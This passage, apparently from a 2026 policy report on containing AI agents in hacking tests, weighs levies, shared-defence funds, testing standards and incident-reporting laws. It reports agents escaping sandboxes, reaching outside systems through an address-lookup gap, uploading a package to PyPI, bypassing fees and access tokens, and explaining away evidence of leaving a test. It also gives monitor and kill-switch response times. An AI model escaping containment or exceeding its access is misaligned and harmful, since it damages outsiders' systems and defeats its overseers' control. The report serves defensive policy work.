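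In 2015, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten compared how quickly 62 countries had removed Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of computers. They found that national clean-up centres had no visible effect on the speed of removal. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had cut the worm off from its creators.

Conficker was a hard test, because providers may have ignored a worm that no longer did much harm. But the comparison suggests that shared defence can fail when its last step depends on people who have little reason to act. The many unfixed Glasswing findings may be another example.

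### What to charge for

The best-known proposals to charge AI companies are meant for purposes other than shared defence. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that governments could take perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, to share the gains with people whose jobs AI might replace. Trout's industry fund would collect money after a catastrophe. A levy for shared defence would collect a smaller amount every year, and its designers would first have to choose what to tax.

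Revenue is fairly easy to measure and reflects ability to pay, but it has little to do with how a company runs its tests. For example, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never for sale.

Another option is to base the levy on computing power, which regulators already use to decide which models need closer attention. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. But a levy on computing would also tax precautions that use a lot of computing, such as OpenAI's expanded monitoring.

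Of the possible bases for a levy, the number of high-risk test runs tracks the danger most closely but is the hardest to define. A developer could reduce its bill by merging ten short runs into one long one. Charging for the hours that agents spend with internet access would prevent this, but it would have missed the runs in Anthropic's July findings, because Anthropic believed they were offline. A better rule would charge for every hacking run unless the developer could prove that someone had checked the network, a check that Anthropic and Irregular had failed to make.

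### Flat and variable rates

In the containment model, a flat charge of $2 million per test raises money but doesn't change how much the developer spends on containment. Suppose instead that the levy starts at $2 million and falls by 80 cents for every dollar the developer spends on effective containment. An extra dollar of containment then costs the developer only 20 cents, so it spends $2.30 million, the best amount for everyone.

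| $ millions per test | Flat levy | Levy that falls with containment |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on containment | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Levy paid | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| Developer's expected cost, including levy | 3.69 | 2.66 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | 4.00 | 0.80 |

The variable levy is better for both the developer and outsiders, but it raises only 8% as much money. A government that wanted both better containment and a large fund would probably need two charges, such as a small tax on revenue and a variable charge on risky tests.

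The right discount equals outsiders' share of the total loss from an incident. That share is 80% in this example, but it is unknown in practice. Auditors would also have to judge whether the precautions worked. Otherwise, a developer could earn the discount by buying expensive security products that did nothing to contain its agents.

This only partly addresses the complaint that a levy taxes careful and careless developers alike, because a careful developer would still pay the tax on revenue. But a careful developer also benefits from safer software, so it is reasonable to ask it to contribute.

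The money from a flat levy could reduce harm too. To pay for itself by preventing testing accidents alone, $2 million of shared defence would have to halve the $4 million that outsiders expect to lose from them. That seems unlikely, so the case for the spending depends mainly on the protection it gives against criminals, which is a reason for taxpayers or the wider software industry to pay some of the cost.

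### Dividing a $100 million fund

Suppose five developers together have to contribute $100 million a year. A levy on revenue would have to be 0.1%, and a levy on high-risk runs would have to be $1,000 per run.

| Developer | Revenue ($ billions) | High-risk runs | Payment by revenue ($ millions) | Payment by runs ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20,000 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 25 | 50,000 | 25 | 50 |
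| C | 10 | 15,000 | 10 | 15 |
| D | 4.5 | 10,000 | 4.5 | 10 |
| E | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |

A earns the most and would prefer to pay by runs, while B tests the most and would prefer to pay by revenue. E, a new company, would pay 1% of its revenue if charged by runs, ten times the rate it would pay if charged by revenue.

If the government fixes the total in advance, some payers' bills can rise even though they have changed nothing. Suppose B moved 40,000 of its runs onto networks that an auditor had confirmed were offline, leaving 60,000 taxable runs. To keep raising $100 million, the government would have to charge about $1,667 per run, and E's bill would rise to $8.3 million. With a fixed rate of $1,000 per run, the fund would shrink to $60 million and nobody else would pay more. A fixed rate seems fairer, since the fund should need less money if there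 are fewer dangerous tests.

A government could exempt small companies from a levy to help new competitors. But a small company's agent can do as much harm as a large company's, so it would make more sense to exempt them from a tax on revenue than from a charge on risky tests.

### Who spends the money, and whether victims can claim

If developers controlled the shared defence fund, they might spend it on software they use or on flaws their own models are good at finding. Maintainers know better what they need, which may be a part-time colleague rather than another scan. An independent public body could run the fund, as the US Coast Guard runs the oil spill fund, and maintainers and platforms could help set its priorities.

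Letting victims claim from a fund would help those whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. In the earlier example, 4,000 organisations lost $10,000 each. A $100 million fund could pay all of them and have $60 million left. Ticong advises affected companies to record their staff time and outside expenses from the start, and a fund could base its payments on such records. The fund should then recover the money from the developer responsible. Otherwise, the developer would have no more reason to be careful than one paying a flat insurance premium.

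Untraced harm from agent tests would be much harder to cover than untraced oil spills. An oil slick of unknown origin probably came from a ship, pipeline or well in the industry that pays the tax, whereas criminals commit most unexplained intrusions. A fund would soon run out of money if it paid for every unexplained intrusion, so it could pay only when there was some evidence of a test. It would depend on developers to search their logs and report what they found.

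### Effects on testing and on gifts

A levy on runs could discourage tests that protect the public. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Mythos Preview, a run of 100 million tokens costs $2,500 to $12,500. A $1,000 charge would add 8% to 40% to that, and proportionally more for a developer that runs its own model at cost. Some developers would test less, or use shorter runs that reveal less about what a model can do. A levy on revenue avoids this problem because one more test doesn't change the bill. Reducing the charge to almost nothing for well-contained tests would also help.

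A company can change or end a voluntary programme when its priorities change, which weakens the argument developers might make that they already give enough. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that critics see AI companies' gifts partly as an attempt to win public goodwill. Anthropic has said it will commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which could make payments directly to groups that AI has harmed, but shareholders still have to approve the fund.

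Credits are especially useful to the donor, because security teams that use them come to depend on its products. They can still do a lot of good, as the Firefox fix shows, and a recipient may not care why the donor gave them. A government could let developers pay part of a levy in credits, valued at what they cost to supply. If credits priced at $1 cost 30 cents to supply, a developer that owed $50 million could give credits priced at $50 million and would still owe $35 million in cash, which could pay people to fix the flaws.

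## Testing standards: what they require and whether such standards work

A testing standard helps keep an agent inside its test by setting requirements that evaluators must meet before and during a risky run. A shared defence fund doesn't do this, though it can make other people's computers safer.

### What a standard would require

A requirement is useful only if someone can tell whether the evaluator has met it. "Use appropriate isolation" is too vague to check. A better requirement would be for a second person to confirm before each run that the agent can't reach the internet, and to sign a record of the check.

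A standard for hacking tests could have seven parts:

- Scope: the evaluator lists in writing which systems the agent may attack, and gives the agent the same limits.
- Isolation: someone checks that the agent can reach only those systems.
- Monitoring: people or software that know the scope watch every run as it happens.
- Stopping: a named person on duty can end a run without asking permission.
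- Partners: the contract says which firm carries out each check, and the developer confirms that it has.
- Notice: the developer promptly tells the owner of any system an agent entered, including which credentials to replace.
- Records: the evaluator keeps logs that the agent can't alter, and searches them regularly.

Some parts of a testing standard depend on others. Anthropic notified its victims three days after finding the July incidents, but the earliest break-ins had happened about three months before. With a strict deadline for notice, the earliest victims would have been notified at most three days sooner, while a required monthly search of the logs could have led to notice about two months sooner.

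Authority to stop a run may also achieve little if nobody uses it, as with OpenAI's alarm in June. A standard could require staff to stop a suspicious run unless they have a reason to let it continue.

### What developers have adopted

Anthropic's rules for its evaluation partners are already close to such a standard. Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to use a sandbox without internet access, and to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is offline. Partners should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. If a run goes outside its scope, a monitor should end it and alert a person. Evaluators should tell the model that it "should not" access the internet, rather than that it has no access, because that might be false.

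The rules don't cover notifying victims or how long to keep records. Anthropic also didn't describe any audit of its partners or any penalty for breaking the rules.

| Date (2026) | Organisation | Change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Pause an activity if staff can't clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes | Depends on staff following the rule |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Rules for evaluation partners | Allows internet access in some cases |
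| October 1 | AISI | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, redesigned tests | First phase of the work |
| October 9 | Anthropic | No live internet in internal evaluations | Doesn't cover other internal use |
| November 9 | OpenAI | Central system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | Somebody or something must first give the order |
| November 18 | OpenAI | Published policy of training frontier models offline | Models regain internet access when staff start using them |

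The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests after its August incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI made the three changes it had promised, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations.

Anthropic's October change, also described in Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), is simpler. It removes live internet access from evaluations instead of relying on the model to use it properly. But some cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came from ordinary staff work. In one type of case, Claude got around a fee or an access token to reach data. Because the ban applies to evaluations, it would not prevent an employee's agent from doing the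 same.

### The September escape

When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI says they are "expected to pause the activity". This rule soon had a serious test.

On September 20, an agent in a training run used a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses to send a question to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run only after two and a half hours, five times as long as the rule allows. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company's kill switch had failed.

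The monitoring worked much better than it had in July, when OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack nine days after it began. Stopping the run was the weak point. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, its central halt system, on its *Safety* news page. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher writing a stop function. Frontier research models also halt if Control Room breaks down. The 35-second delay occurs because the servers briefly store permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

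Those 35 seconds are a small part of the response time. If detection takes 15 minutes, starting a human review takes another three and the teams use their full 30 minutes, the agent can act for about 49 minutes. A response that fast might have stopped most of the attack on Hugging Face, which took up to 13 hours to reach its full extent. It would have helped less with the package that Claude uploaded to PyPI, which 15 systems ran within about an hour. When harm spreads quickly, software has to act before a person does. Anthropic's new monitor can block an action before it runs, and OpenAI now automatically stops a research job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

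OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for later stages. Once employees start using a model for their own work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's training. Unreleased models can therefore still reach outsiders' systems even if frontier training no longer uses the live internet.

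Developers can also relax their own rules. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI might have already passed its own red lines. OpenAI promises in its safety framework to halt development at a certain level of risk, but that promise is voluntary in the United States.

### Official standards

In February 2026 CAISI, the American government's AI standards centre, began an initiative with industry to develop voluntary standards for agents. Much of this work concerns agents that businesses use rather than agents being tested. A developer could follow the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on when to strengthen safeguards and still run its tests on a badly isolated network.

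Governments also cooperate on testing methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from a network of ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. In October, the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that its work with developers could later inform formal standards, but that it wasn't seeking to impose requirements. It could hardly do so, because it has no legal power even to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

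The European Union has more power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that sign the code promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of it and, in many cases, to let outsiders evaluate the model. But the code doesn't explain in detail what counts as "appropriate" access for those evaluators. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a model that a developer never intends to release, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

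### State laws on reporting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours. This approach is meant to let companies choose their own precautions while giving the government evidence to check them.

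Companies write their own frameworks, which is a weakness because a company that promises little can easily comply. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from other dangerous industries, to find out what each framework commits its company to do.

SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under this deception provision, but many smaller break-ins would not. Compulsory reports go to the state, not to the organisation whose passwords the agent copied.

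OpenAI has backed a law to fill this gap. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for prompt written notice to victims when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security controls and materially affects its systems or confidential information. This rule would have covered most of the known break-ins, but not the edits to DseWiki, because agents could post there without breaking in.

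Lehane also supported two California bills that the legislature had passed by September: SB 813, on approving independent bodies to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills in its September announcement, but changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and Amodei's plan

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. According to a Politico article republished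 by Lieu's office (2026), the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report serious safety incidents.

A shutdown requirement would have addressed the delay in September but would not have helped Anthropic's victims, because Anthropic didn't notice the break-ins until months after the runs had ended. The revenue threshold would also exempt most evaluation partners, even though several incidents came from a partner's network.

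Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

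Evaluators inside the company could see records that developers have withheld from outside reviewers. But mandatory outside testing would mean more tests, some of them on partners' networks like the one that exposed Anthropic's victims. Without a containment standard, the plan could increase the risk to bystanders in the short run. The waiting period is meant to address AI progress that outpaces safety work, and wouldn't make any single test safer.

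David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by burdening smaller rivals. The concern is reasonable when the largest developers help write the rules, but it applies less to a rule about checking a network, because such a rule costs little to follow and is easy for outsiders to understand. Others will find the plan too weak, including the non-profits that are suing to block further development of the most advanced models.

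On November 30, OpenAI suggested that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't settle where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* attempts a method, which is to require structured safety documentation before frontier training continues. It says that documentation as rigorous as that in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

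### Penetration testing and biosafety

Companies have long paid security experts to break into their systems, a practice called penetration testing. The client and the testers sign a document that lists the permitted targets and methods, gives emergency contacts and protects the testers from prosecution. This arrangement works well enough that banks let testers attack their live systems.

Permission for a test has to come from someone with the authority to give it. In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired two testers to break into a county courthouse, and the sheriff arrested them because he thought the state had no authority to approve it. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. The problem is worse when an AI agent leaves its test, because nobody has obtained consent from the owners of the systems it reaches. A human tester also usually knows when they have left the client's network,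 whereas Anthropic's models explained away strong evidence that they had left the test.

Biological laboratories offer a closer comparison, because they also try to contain something that can spread on its own. Strict rules have not always been enough there. For about 12 years, an American army laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories that expected dead samples. It treated and tested the samples, but the tests were too weak to detect the few spores that survived. A network check can fail in the same way if it covers only the most obvious routes to the internet. The September escape used an address lookup service rather than an ordinary web connection.

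In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a licensed site in southern England shared by a publicly funded institute and Merial, a vaccine company. Investigators thought it had probably leaked from old drains. The organisations involved had known the drains needed work but disagreed about who should pay. The outbreak cost the government about £47 million and farmers about £100 million. Some farmers whose animals never caught the disease sued over the restrictions on moving them, but in 2009 a court rejected their claims for purely financial losses. The licence had not settled who was responsible for the drains or ensured that victims could recover their losses.

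These failures don't show that biosafety rules are useless. Laboratories without such rules would probably have more accidents, but they would also be less likely to record them, so a fair comparison is difficult.

### Payment cards and privacy seals

Since 2004, the major card companies have required businesses that handle card payments to meet a common security standard. Large businesses need an assessor to confirm that they comply. An assessor certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and by December attackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers. The attackers got in with a contractor's credentials, and Target's staff did not act on warnings from its security software. Each of these weaknesses has a parallel in the AI incidents.

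Card companies have often said that no breached business was fully compliant when it was breached. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because investigators who look for violations at a hacked company will usually find one. Companies also fall out of compliance between inspections. In Verizon's assessments, 55% of organisations were still fully compliant at an interim check in 2016, but only 28% were in 2019. A yearly certificate would be even less informative about AI tests, because evaluators may change the network for every test.

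A certificate can even attract less trustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) compared websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe with other popular sites, using data from a service that checked sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The seal was fairly easy to get, and a site with a poor reputation had more to gain from it.

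Edelman's result doesn't apply to every certificate. A competing seal from BBBOnline had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that carried it were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

Part of the problem is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some plants, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at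 once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. AI developers could copy all of them by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors and rechecks some of their work. But there are only a few frontier developers, and an auditor might still hope for other work from them.

### Costs of a standard

A test without internet access may miss some of a model's abilities. In the earlier example, a test was worth $8 million to everyone and cost $3.30 million with the best containment, a net benefit of $4.70 million. An offline version that cost $0.5 million, including the remaining risk, would be better if it kept more than 65% of the original test's value. If it kept less, a standard that banned internet access completely would do more harm than good. Anthropic allows for this in its partner rules, under which it considers live access when evaluators can reliably detect and halt runs that go out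 of scope.

The fixed costs of compliance could exclude independent evaluators. If complying cost $300,000 a year, it would add 3% to the costs of a firm with a $10 million testing budget but double the costs of a university group with a $300,000 budget. Fewer independent tests would leave the public more dependent on what developers say about their own models. Free tools help, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that safety non-profits in several countries have adopted AISI's tools. A public testing facility could also spread the cost, but one error there could expose outsiders to many evaluators' agents, as happened with Irregular's shared environment.

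People can follow a procedure without achieving its purpose. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer. Those reviewers would still have complied with a standard that only required a person to review each warning. Surprise exercises would be a better test. An auditor could secretly open a harmless connection in a practice network and measure how long the evaluator took to find it.

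Rules can also become outdated as models improve. Kovacs (2026) reported on December 2, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult practice network built by the AI Security Institute (AISI). If a standard applied only to models that passed a particular test, regulators would have to keep replacing the test. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the efficacy and limits of monitoring methods "poorly understood" and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. A requirement that the agent has no route to the internet should therefore last longer than a requirement to use a particular monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their newest models attack their sandboxes, a check that becomes more demanding as the models improve.

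### Standards in court

A written standard would make it easier for a court to decide whether a developer was negligent. The victim could show that the developer skipped a step its industry considered basic, instead of having to persuade the court that a precaution was worth its cost. If a law made the standard compulsory, breaking it could by itself establish carelessness in many American courts.

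Meeting the standard wouldn't necessarily protect the developer from liability. In a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. A developer that followed an outdated standard could be held liable for the same reason.

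Legislators can give compliant businesses more protection. In Nevada, a business that meets the payment card standard is generally not liable for damages from a data breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Such a rule encourages compliance, but a weak standard would leave outsiders with larger expected losses. In the earlier example, if a similar law for AI tests treated $1 million of containment spending as sufficient, outsiders' expected losses would be $2.9 million per test, compared with $0.8 million at the best level of spending.

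A standard alone can't remove the economic loss rule, but a law that set the standard could also let victims claim the cost of an investigation.

### Data for insurers

Insurers need to know whether tests that meet the standard cause fewer losses. Incident counts alone would take a long time to show this. Suppose ordinary tests cause one incident per 47,000 runs, the rate in Anthropic's July search, and the standard halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an insurer would need about 68 incidents, which would take more than 4 million runs split equally between ordinary tests and tests that meet the standard. That is 30 times as many runs as Anthropic searched in July.

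Counting near misses could show sooner whether testing standards work. If blocked escape attempts and failed network checks were 50 times as common as incidents, about 85,000 runs would be enough, provided that near misses fell in the same proportion as incidents. Developers would all have to count near misses the same way and record how many runs had internet access and how long each stop took. An insurer would have to be careful about raising premiums for every near miss, because the developers that looked hardest would then pay the most. It could instead charge more when records were missing or an auditor found an unreported escape attempt.
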